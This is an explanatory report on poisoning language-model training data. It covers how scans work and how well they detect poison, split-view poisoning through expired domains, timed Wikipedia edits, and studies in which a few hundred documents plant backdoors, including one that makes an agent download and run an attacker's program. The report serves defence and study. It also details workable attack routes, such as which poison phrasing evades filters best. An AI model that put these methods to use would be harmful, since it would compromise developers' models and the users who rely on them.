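# Scanning training and fine-tuning data for poisoned examples: methods, coverage, limits and timing

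## How training data gets poisoned and where a scan can look

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker adds or alters examples in that data so that the trained model behaves in a way its developer does not want. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers devised an attack on a system that generated signatures for computer worms. By 2008, another group had shown that training a spam filter on spam padded with words from ordinary emails could make it block legitimate messages.

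Developers train language models in two stages, each with its own corpus, or collection of documents and examples. In pretraining, a model learns to predict how text continues by training on a vast corpus of general text, most of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the same model further on a much smaller corpus that demonstrates particular behaviour, such as answering questions well or refusing dangerous requests. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. No team of people can read that much, so developers rely on scans, which are automated checks of a corpus, or of a model trained on it, for signs of poisoning. What a scan can find depends a good deal on the attacker's goal.

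### Backdoors and other kinds of poison

A poisoned example is a training example that someone has added or altered to give the model an unwanted behaviour. Often that behaviour is a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a harmless backdoor. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an openly published language model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining on a mixture of clean and poisoned text. Afterwards the model wrote English as before, but switched to German when the trigger appeared. A poisoned example for this purpose might be an English article with a nonsense word in the middle and German from there on.

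The attack success rate, which is the share of outputs in which the model changed language when the trigger was present, came close to 100 per cent. The model still stayed in English at a high rate when there was no trigger, and also when the input contained a similar but different string. A tester who does not know the trigger will therefore see normal behaviour, and standard evaluations can miss a backdoor completely.

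Triggers vary widely. Early attacks on language models used a rare string such as "cf", according to Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, but a trigger can also be a type of sentence structure or a topic. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) adds writing style to the list. A filter for strange strings will find "cf" easily but will miss a text that is unusual only in its writing style.

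Some poison has no trigger. AIhub's *What is AI poisoning* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who publishes many free web pages stating that eating lettuce cures cancer. A model trained on those pages may repeat the claim to anyone who asks about cancer treatment. The article also describes an experiment in which researchers replaced 0.001 per cent of a dataset's tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat harmful medical claims, yet they scored normally on benchmarks. Pages like these may be fluent and well formed, so a scan can detect them only by checking whether their claims are true or by finding that too many pages make the same odd claim.

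Other attackers try to make the model worse at everything, which NIST calls availability poisoning. A simple version swaps the labels on training examples, so that spam is marked as legitimate and legitimate mail as spam, though it may take a large share of the data to do much damage. Futurism has described a current campaign, Poison Fountain, that asks website owners to hide links to faulty code in their pages so that crawlers gathering training data will pick it up. General damage is the easiest harm to notice because the usual performance measures fall. But this happens only after the developer has paid for the training, which is a reason to check the data first.

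### Who can write to a corpus, and how often it changes

Anyone with a website could plant poisoned examples in pretraining data. Common Crawl, a foundation that archives the web and gives the archive away, shows how much there is to scan. Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026) reported in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* that its August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, all fetched between 7 and 20 August. About a third of the pages, 0.7 billion, came from addresses that no earlier crawl had visited, so a developer who had scanned every previous archive would not have scanned them. Pages at the old addresses may also have changed.

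Wikipedia is smaller and has editors who undo malicious changes, but it too accepts text from strangers. It publishes a snapshot, a fixed copy of its contents, twice a month. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance written with American, British and New Zealand agencies, distinguishes such collections from curated datasets like LAION-2B and COYO-700M. The publisher of this kind of curated dataset may distribute a list of web addresses and leave the material on other people's sites. The list can stay the same for years while whoever controls those sites changes the material.

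Fine-tuning data comes from fewer contributors than pretraining data. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes three ways to assemble it: merging existing datasets, generating examples with another model, and having people write or select them. Much of this material comes from crowdsourcing and open-source contributions, which *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out are hard for organisations to vet. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker might get a job with a contractor, but concede that researchers have studied how practical this is much less than they have studied tampering with the web.

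Outsiders can also break into the contractors that supply training data. Mercor recruits specialists in fields such as medicine and law to produce this data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In April 2026 it confirmed a security breach, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected by an attack on LiteLLM, a widely used software library. The reports concern stolen data, and Nolan mentions no tampering. Still, an intruder who can copy a vendor's files may also be able to edit them, and Mercor's files go to several of the largest developers. Data from contractors changes with each delivery, which might come every week or twice a year.

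The fastest-changing training data comes from users who may not realize they are writing it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on users' responses. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' reactions into reward signals, updates the model, tests it and releases the new version. The whole process takes about five hours.

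Finally, insiders can reach data that outsiders cannot. An employee with access to the storage can alter data after it has passed every intake check, even a corpus that nobody expects to change again. This is why the Australian Cyber Security Centre asks organisations to protect data from their own staff as well as intruders from the moment it arrives.

### What a scan examines

The simplest scans judge one example at a time. A rule might reject documents that contain long runs of random characters, or a language model might score each question and answer for suspicion. These scans suit data that arrives in a stream because they need only the example itself. Another single-example test, which NIST describes as an early method for spam filters, takes more work. It adds a training example, measures the filter's accuracy again, and discards the example if accuracy has dropped. This is practical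 for a small classifier but not for billions of web pages.

A more fundamental limit of checking examples one at a time is clean-label poisoning, in which every poisoned example has a label that a human reviewer would accept as correct. For instance, a picture labeled "dog" does show a dog, or an answer fits its question. Nothing is wrong with any single example, and the harm comes from some feature that the poisoned examples share.

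A scan that compares examples across a dataset may find that shared feature. One approach looks for outliers, examples that are far from the rest by some statistical measure. Another, activation clustering, passes the training examples through a model, records the internal numbers each one produces, and groups the examples by the similarity of those numbers. If the model processes backdoored examples differently from clean ones, they may form their own group. These methods need an assembled dataset with enough poisoned examples to form a pattern. NIST reports that they work better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data and worse against stealthy attacks.

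Integrity checks can detect changes made to a dataset after its publisher released it. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. If a publisher releases hashes with the dataset, a developer can recompute them after downloading and discard whatever does not match. A digital signature adds evidence of who approved a given version. Neither shows whether the data was clean when the publisher computed the hashes, so if the lettuce pages were already in the dataset, they will pass the check. For freshly crawled pages, there is often no trusted earlier version to compare with.

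An integrity check can expose deletion, a kind of tampering that leaves a content scan with nothing to flag. Fendley and colleagues observe that almost all research on poisoning concerns text that attackers insert or replace, and that hardly anyone has studied deletion. If someone removed every refusal from a fine-tuning set, only harmless examples would remain, but a record of which files should be there would reveal what was missing.

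### When a scan can run

A developer can first scan new data when it arrives, before it joins the corpus. At that point, the developer still knows which supplier sent it and can refuse the whole delivery. The scan is usually incremental, covering only what has changed since the last one, so it takes little compute. It may miss poison whose pattern appears only when several deliveries are combined.

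Developers can also scan on a fixed schedule, whether or not new data has arrived. A full scan of the corpus picks up alterations made in storage and applies newer detectors to data that was admitted under older ones. The interval between scans limits the exposure window, the time during which poisoned data sits undetected in the corpus and can go into training. If a monthly scan would catch a poisoned example, one planted the day after a scan could still be used in training for about a month. The right interval depends on how quickly the corpus changes and how much a scan costs.

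Just before a pretraining or fine-tuning run, the developer can freeze the dataset and scan exactly the files the model will learn from (a pre-training-run scan). The developer has by then merged sources, removed duplicates and chosen how much of each source to use, so the frozen set may differ considerably from any data scanned earlier. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends cleaning the data regularly, and especially before every process that adjusts a model's parameters. It also recommends checking the database's integrity when a run opens it, and aborting the run and auditing the data if the database's certificate fails.

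The last place a scan can look is the trained model. A scan here may try to reconstruct a trigger or look for unusual internal activity, and it can find the effects of poison that every data scan missed. It is also the main recourse for a developer who downloads a model someone else trained, since the attacker may have interfered with the training procedure and there may be no corpus to inspect. The disadvantage is that by the time the scan finds something, the money for training has been spent, and the developer must still work out which examples were responsible.

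A five-hour cycle like Cursor's leaves little time between these stages, because data that arrives in the morning has changed the model by the afternoon. Cursor tests each new version for significant regressions before releasing it. These tests should catch a general fall in quality, but a backdoor that doesn't change ordinary behaviour could pass them.

### Recall, false positives and coverage

Suppose a fine-tuning corpus contains 10,000 examples, of which 100 carry poison, and a scan produces the following (invented) result.

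| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poisoned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of poisoned examples that the scan flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2 per cent. Even with these rates, 198 of the 288 flagged examples are clean, so a reviewer who reads them all will find poison in fewer than one in three. Overall accuracy is a worse guide than either rate, because this scan classifies 97.9 per cent of the examples correctly, while a scan that flagged nothing would classify 99 per cent correctly.

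Recall and the false positive rate have to be considered together. Many detectors give each example a score and flag everything above a threshold, and lowering the threshold generally catches more poison but raises more false alarms. Flagging the entire corpus would give a recall of 100 per cent. The number of false alarms also depends on the size of the corpus. In a set of 10,000 short examples, a 2 per cent false positive rate means an afternoon or two of reading, but on Common Crawl's August archive it would mean some 43 million clean pages flagged. A scan with 90 per cent recall may still miss enough poison to matter, because a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough for a backdoor even in a very large corpus.

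The 90 per cent figure also has to be read against the poison used in the test. Measuring recall requires knowing which examples are poisoned, so testers ordinarily plant them. If 90 of the 100 planted examples used a rare string as their trigger and 10 used a writing style, a scan that caught only the rare-string examples would have 100 per cent recall on that attack and zero on the other. Its overall recall of 90 per cent would only reflect the proportions in which the tester mixed the two, and a real attacker who used only writing style would get every example past the scan.

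Attackers can also study the defence. NIST recounts how Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 published defences by designing an attack for each one. Those defences protected finished models from deceptive inputs, so the result does not carry over directly to scans of training data. The same reasoning still applies, because testing a detector only on well-known attacks does not show how well it would work against an attacker who knows its design. NIST adds that defenders adopt many protections in this field because they appear to work, without proof that they will.

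A recall figure therefore needs to be reported with its conditions, including the type of trigger, the amount of poison and the kind of surrounding text. A scan's coverage is the kinds of poison, and the parts of the corpus, for which its recall is known. The scan in the table might have a recall of 100 per cent for rare-string triggers in English questions and answers when 1 per cent of the examples are poisoned. Its recall for the same trigger in computer code, or when one example in a million is poisoned, is unknown until someone measures it.

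## Wikipedia dumps and expired web domains: poison that arrives between checks

A recall figure applies only to the files that a scan examined. If an attacker can change the data after the check, or get an edit copied into the corpus minutes before a moderator removes it, the quality of the detector hardly matters. Hundreds of earlier papers had assumed that an attacker could tamper with a training set and studied the consequences. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways an attacker could get the poison in, both of which depend on timing.

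### Datasets made of links

LAION-400M, a dataset for training image models, is a list of 408 million web addresses with captions, and developers download the pictures themselves. Publishers share addresses because storing the pictures would be expensive and passing them on could raise privacy or copyright problems. Developers therefore download the pictures after the publisher collected them, sometimes years later. Carlini and colleagues call an attack in this interval split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the developer see different things at the same address.

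An attacker can change what an address returns by buying the domain. Website owners only lease their domain names, and when they stop paying, anyone else can take over the name and serve new pictures at the old addresses. To find out how common this is, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then worked out how much of each dataset an attacker with $1,000 could control. These are six of their results:

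| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| Conceptual Captions (CC-3M) | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
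| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones can be exposed too. The researchers checked COYO-700M on the day it was released and found that $1,000 would already buy enough expired domains to control 0.1 per cent of it. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting web addresses, and some of the domains collected early on had expired before the dataset was published.

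At 2023 prices, $60 worth of expired domains would have given an attacker control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. The attacker could not have changed the captions, which are in the published list, and would have had to find pictures whose captions already suited the purpose. This was not much of an obstacle when Carlini and colleagues tested it. They picked suitable captions from domains costing $1,000 in total, replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time, and made a safety filter treat a chosen picture as indecent more than 90 per cent of the time.

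Split-view poisoning harms only people who download the dataset after the attacker takes over the domain, so the researchers counted such downloads. They bought six expired domains from each dataset, answered every request for a picture with a "not found" error and logged where each request came from. To exclude ordinary web traffic, they counted only computers that requested at least 90 per cent of a dataset's addresses on those domains and sent at least half their requests to those addresses. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Some users fetched all of Conceptual 12M, a larger relative of CC-3M, within hours, while others took several weeks. A developer who scans pictures as they arrive during a weeks-long download is still receiving unchecked ones long after the first scan.

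The researchers checked whether anyone had already carried out this attack by looking for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and whose images had also changed. In CC-3M, for which they had the original images, they found one such domain among those hosting more than ten images. A domain speculator had bought it and was returning advertisements. In LAION-400M, some 183 million images had changed between November 2021 and August 2022 by a strict measure of similarity. The researchers inspected a few thousand of the domains involved, including the 700 with the most changes, and found no case of the attack.

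This is fairly good evidence against a large attack before August 2022, but much weaker evidence against a small one, because 1,000 poisoned pictures would be easy to overlook among 183 million changed ones. The search would also have missed an attacker who broke into a site without buying its domain.

### Hash checks and the data they throw away

Carlini and colleagues propose a defence that uses a cryptographic hash of every picture. The publisher records the hash with the address and caption when collecting the picture, and the download tool discards any picture that does not match. Recall for split-view poisoning is then effectively 100 per cent, whatever the poison looks like.

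The false positive rate, however, is high. Websites often re-encode, crop or resize their pictures, or replace them with sharper versions, and these harmless changes alter the hash. Carlini and colleagues compared the original CC-3M pictures, downloaded in 2018, with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. The check would have thrown out the other 1.8 million, leaving the developer with a third of the original dataset. If nearly all of those changes were harmless, as the search for real attacks suggests, the false positive rate was about 62 per cent.

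A perceptual hash would keep more of the data. It is computed from what a picture looks like, so resizing the picture changes the hash little. COYO-700M came with hashes of this type. A perceptual hash can separate harmless changes from accidental corruption, but it does little against an attacker who knows about the check, because they can adjust a poisoned picture until its hash matches the original's. Carlini and colleagues conclude that keeping both the security and the data will take a new idea.

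The hash also has to come from the first copy of the picture. If a publisher adds hashes a year after collecting the addresses, and a domain has a new owner by then, the check will accept the new owner's pictures and reject the originals. Carlini and colleagues needed the original LAION-400M files for their search, but nobody had saved more than numerical summaries of the pictures.

Publishing hashes helps only if download tools check them. Before the study, only PubFig and FaceScrub, another dataset of faces, came with cryptographic hashes. Of the six most popular download scripts for each, the researchers found just one that could verify them. After the researchers alerted them, the maintainers of CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B added hashes of the image contents. The researchers also wrote a hash-checking option for img2dataset, the tool responsible for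 about three quarters of the requests to their domains. Three datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, still had no hashes.

LAION-5B, the largest of these datasets, has since changed for a different reason. In late 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found that it contained 1,673 references to images of child abuse. LAION (2024), the non-profit behind the dataset, then released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B, using lists of links and image hashes of suspected abuse material. Such lists catch only files that somebody has already identified, so they would not find a newly made poisoned picture.

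Re-LAION-5B, which LAION continues to offer, still consists of links, with 5.5 billion pairs of images and captions. According to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, LAION's databases store a hash of each image file alongside its address, so a download tool can check whether the file has changed. Many of the addresses date from 2022 or earlier. If they have aged as CC-3M's did, skipping the hash check is riskier now than it was at the start because more domains have expired, but using it also discards more data because more images have changed for harmless reasons.

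### Edits timed to a Wikipedia dump

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, instead publishes snapshots of the site as dumps, files that contain the articles themselves. Everyone who downloads a given dump gets the same text, and nobody can alter it later by taking over a website. The text is vulnerable earlier, when the dump process copies the articles from the live site.

Volunteers revert most Wikipedia vandalism quickly, so a malicious edit made at a random time is unlikely to be live when the dump process copies the page. But dumps started on published dates and went through the articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when the process would reach a particular article, in most cases to within about half an hour. If an attacker edits the article shortly before then, the edit stays in the dump even if a moderator later reverts it on the website. The researchers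 call this frontrunning. It could affect many models, since English Wikipedia supplied over 75 per cent of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model, and 1.5 per cent of the Pile, a large open text corpus.

A timed edit fails if it comes after the dump process has copied the article, or so early that a moderator reverts it first. The researchers estimated how often such edits would succeed, using the uncertainty in their predictions and how quickly editors reverted changes to English Wikipedia between January 2021 and June 2022. About 32 per cent of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. They calculated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of articles.

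The researchers did not edit Wikipedia, so the figure depends on their assumptions. Some of these favour the attacker. The calculation ignores limits on how fast one account can edit and the bans that would soon follow, and it uses the best timing as worked out with hindsight. Other assumptions work against the attacker. The calculation takes the unfavourable end of each timing estimate, allows only one attempt per article, and assumes that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it, which makes moderators look faster than they were.

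Nobody could realistically make hundreds of thousands of malicious edits in a day without Wikipedia noticing, so the 6.5 per cent estimate is more useful as the average chance that a single timed edit gets through, roughly one in fifteen. Carlini and colleagues point out that 6.5 per cent is orders of magnitude more than earlier poisoning attacks required, so an attacker could fall far short of it and still do damage.

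The researchers repeated the analysis for Wikipedias in 35 other languages and found 22 of them easier to poison than the English one. Estimates across the 35 ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2 per cent. Datasets in these languages also tend to contain a larger share of Wikipedia text, because less other text is available.

### Random order and holding periods

Both defences against frontrunning are based on D, the time moderators need to find and undo a bad edit. An attacker who knows when the dump will copy an article needs the edit to last only a few minutes, until the copy is made. If the publisher can make the attacker keep the edit in place for longer than D, moderators will usually remove it before the dump copies it.

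One way to do this is to copy the articles in random order. Suppose that the whole dump takes W hours and may reach any given article at any moment in that time. An edit made during the dump stays live for D hours, so the chance that the process copies the article while the edit is there is about D/W. The share of articles protected is then

1 − D/W.

For English Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues put the average D at 2.5 hours. If the dump takes 24 hours, the protected share is 1 − 2.5/24, or about 89.5 per cent. Spreading the dump over 48 hours would raise it to about 95 per cent.

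Under the formula for random order, over 10 per cent of articles would be exposed, compared with 100 per cent for a fixed order that the attacker knows perfectly. Both figures assume that every edit lasts exactly 2.5 hours, and neither describes a real attack very closely. They are not comparable with the 6.5 per cent that the researchers estimated with no defence, which is a deliberately cautious figure that allows for errors in the attacker's predictions.

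Reversion times also vary widely around the average. Editors make half of their reversions within about five minutes, but a tenth take more than a day. Edits that last that long can get into a day-long dump whatever order the process follows.

Alternatively, the publisher can copy the articles as usual, wait for a period longer than D, apply any reversions that moderators have made in the meantime, and only then release the dump. Lengthening the wait from five minutes to one day would raise the share of reversions caught from 50 to 90 per cent, cutting the vandalism left in the dump to a fifth of what it was.

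During the holding period, the publisher must keep ordinary new edits out of the frozen copy, or attackers would time their edits for the end of the period. It must also accept changes only from trusted moderators. Otherwise an attacker could delete good text from the frozen copy, and nobody would have another chance to restore it.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that both methods have limits. D varies from page to page, and an attacker can choose a neglected article or a language with few moderators. Someone with many accounts can restore an edit each time a moderator removes it, which weakens the protection from random order. If an edit looks correct to human readers but still affects a model, no one will revert it, so waiting doesn't help and finding it requires scanning the text itself.

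The methods do not transfer to a general web crawl either, because Common Crawl has no moderators and an honest website may completely rewrite a page between crawls. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers might accept a claim or caption only if it appears on many separate sites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them, but they leave the details to others. Attackers can also add text to pages they don't own, for instance through comments, without buying a domain.

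All these defences assume an honest publisher. A compromised publisher could send different files to different developers, each with matching hashes. To expose this, the researchers propose public logs of what publishers distribute, like those that already record websites' security certificates.

### Wikimedia dumps in 2026

Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the frontrunning problem before the paper came out. The foundation has since rebuilt its dump system, apparently for other reasons. Until January 2026, it made dumps on the 1st and 20th of each month. It then dropped the mid-month run and began publishing a new set of files, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a page on its public task tracker. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* directs users to the new files and marks the old XML dumps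 as deprecated. However, engineers do not plan to end the old job that exports current articles.

Under the monthly schedule, attackers have fewer dumps to target, but a poisoned edit that gets into one stays in the newest available copy for a month. Previously, a new dump would have replaced that copy within 19 days.

The new files do not appear to use either of the proposed defences. The export starts on the 1st of the month. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps*, the engineers give simpler code and greater reliability as their aims and do not mention a random order or a holding period. A test export of the complete history of English Wikipedia took about 26 hours, which would be long enough for random order to work well, but an export of that length does not offer the same protection if its order is predictable.

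The estimate of 6.5 per cent does not apply to the new system. Carlini and colleagues derived it from a process that copied articles one after another from the live site. The new exports draw on a table of current pages that Wikimedia updates once a day, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*. Someone would have to measure the new process to know whether it is easier or harder to exploit.

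Wikimedia strengthened its integrity checks by including a list of SHA-256 hashes with each new export, so developers can confirm that their copy matches the one Wikimedia made (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*). The hashes don't detect malicious edits that were already in the text at export.

Newer data on reversions also raises doubts about how much a one-day hold would catch. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Spike*, an engineer counted reversions across all Wikimedia projects over their whole history and found that only 55 per cent came within 48 hours. A colleague replied that the count was full of errors, and that in a sample from English Wikipedia, half of the supposed reversions after 48 hours were not real. Using a more reliable marker that exists for edits since 2020, the colleague found that 70 per cent of reversions came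 within 48 hours, or 78 per cent on Wikipedias alone.

That is still well below the 90 per cent in one day that Carlini and colleagues reported, but the two counts measure different things. Their count relied on the wording of editors' comments and made reversions look faster than they were. Wikimedia's count includes many late reversions unrelated to vandalism, such as the removal of links that had become unnecessary. A one-day hold would probably catch fewer than 90 per cent of all reversions, and perhaps a higher share of those that undo malicious edits.

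Developers can also hold back some edits themselves. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial data service, gives each revision a revert-risk score, a machine-learning estimate of how likely editors are to undo it. In *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert*, Wikimedia Enterprise suggests that customers use the score to decide whether to take an edit or wait for the next one. The service also flags articles less than 90 days old that no experienced editor has reviewed.

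The score predicts whether an edit will be reverted, not whether it is malicious. In Wikimedia Enterprise's example, an editor with 1,632 previous edits tried to simplify one table cell in the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics, and the model put the risk of reversion at 72 per cent. A developer who held back every edit scoring above 50 per cent would delay some ordinary edits like this one, but the delay does little harm if the developer can keep the previous version of the page in the meantime.

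A developer who uses the free monthly dumps can get much the same effect by waiting. Someone who downloads the June dump and starts training in July can check Wikipedia's public edit history for revisions in the dump that editors have since reverted, and restore the text from before those edits. This would undo most frontrunning, since the attack relies on an edit that moderators soon notice. It would not help with a plausible falsehood in an article that hardly anyone reads, which could remain in every later dump.

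## A few hundred poisoned documents in a web-scale corpus

Wikipedia supplies only a small part of a modern pretraining corpus. Most of the rest comes from unmoderated web crawls, so a developer who wants to find poison there has to scan the text itself. How thorough the scan must be depends on how many poisoned documents an attack needs. At least one kind of backdoor needs only a few hundred, so a scan that misses a few hundred pages in a billion could let the attack succeed. Missing that many would do no harm if the attack needed one page in every thousand.

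### 250 documents, whatever the size of the corpus

Earlier research on pretraining usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1 per cent. On that assumption, large models look fairly safe, because 0.1 per cent of a 260-billion-token corpus is 260 million tokens, far more text than most attackers could place. Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

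The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish when it saw a trigger. Each contained a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers tested each model on 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

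The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035 per cent for the smallest model, about twenty times the share, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. The models also learned the backdoor after training on a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came in between. Souly and colleagues note that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which may offset the extra clean data.

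They found the same pattern with the backdoor that switches from English to German, and again in fine-tuning. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, reached an attack success rate above 80 per cent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the fine-tuning set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) even strengthened some backdoors by adding clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned ones, although they still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. By contrast, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) that general damage to a model's quality grows with the poisoned share.

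The figure of 250 comes from an easy case, a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says in its summary that nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that earlier researchers had more trouble planting backdoors that insert bad code or bypass safety training. The gibberish models had also only been pretrained. When Souly and colleagues further trained a Pythia model with the German backdoor on 2,000 German questions with English answers, the attack success rate fell almost to zero. The test unusually favoured the defender, because the extra training demonstrated the exact opposite of the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted has to rely on ordinary safety training covering it by chance.

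### A backdoor that outlasts clean training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, which made an agent issue a command to download and run a program from the attacker's server. They used the design of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and trained each model from scratch on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, an open corpus of web text. A full course of later training then turned the models into agents that carry out requests by issuing computer commands. This later training used only clean data, made up of example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and practice tasks that a program could mark.

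The researchers compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could turn up in a user's own request. They gave each agent 32 tries at every test prompt and counted a success if at least one try produced the command, reasoning that a real agent would meet the trigger many times. These are the results after all the later training:

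| Trigger | Poisoned documents | Success in at least one of 32 tries | Success per try |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| File path | about 500,000 (0.1%) | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | about 500,000 (0.1%) | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Rare string | 50,000 (0.01%) | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| Rare string | 2,500 (0.0005%) | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| File path | 250 (0.00005%) | 0.0% | 0.00% |

All five rows describe the 4-billion-parameter model. The two rows for 0.1 per cent are averages of three runs, and the others come from one run each. That probably explains why 2,500 documents appear to work better than 50,000. The 1.4 per cent result still shows that a trace of the backdoor survived, since the same agent never produced the command on those tasks without the trigger. But with 250 documents, the attack failed in all five runs Hu and colleagues tried, across three model sizes and both triggers.

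So the number of documents that worked for gibberish does not work in every case. The reason is unclear because the two studies differ in both the planted behaviour and the later training. Hu and colleagues might have produced a working backdoor with 250 documents if they had planted gibberish, or Souly and colleagues' backdoor might not have survived the full course of later training.

The way the poison was written also made a large difference. Some of the poisoned documents were imitation chat transcripts in which the agent obeyed the trigger. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, for instance in a note about a software change. With the file-path trigger, prose gave the 92.7 per cent success rate and transcripts only 3.2 per cent. The prose is also harder to scan for, because it looks like any other technical writing, while chat transcripts contain markers that a simple rule can find.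 Testing the finished agent would not have helped much to detect the poison, since the poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones and almost never issued the command without the trigger.

Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need near-perfect recall, and they think it is more practical to check an agent's commands before they run. Their results suggest that somewhat lower recall would be enough against this attack. A scan with 99 per cent recall would leave 5,000 of the 500,000 poisoned documents, and six of the seven runs with 2,500 to 50,000 such documents had success rates of 1.4 per cent or less. The seventh run, which used a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 50,000 documents, reached 20.8 per cent. None of the seven combined the largest model with the file-path trigger, the most effective pairing at 0.1 per cent, so the margin of safety for that pairing is unknown.

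### What ordinary cleaning removes

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison directly into the corpus. A real attacker's pages would first have to get through the developer's ordinary cleaning, which discards most of a crawl for reasons unrelated to security. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented language model, rules against very short, very long, repetitive and otherwise unsuitable pages removed 76 per cent of the web text, and a language check removed another 2.5 per cent. DCLM-Baseline, another open corpus, keeps far less of its original pool, 2.1 per cent according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026).

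Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much poison would get through if an attacker posted it in the comment sections of other people's websites. They looked for comment sections in 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies, and ran the pages through the cleaning steps used for Olmo 3. The poison consisted of short questions and answers, about 37 words in total. If an attacker tried a million pages at random, the numbers would fall as follows:

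| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---:|---:|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives when software extracts the text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The three filters together let through 5.5 per cent of the pages that reached them. The chance that a random attempt ends up in the corpus is therefore

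0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13 per cent. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15 per cent.) To get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, an attacker would need about 250 ÷ 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues consider this within reach of automated commenting.

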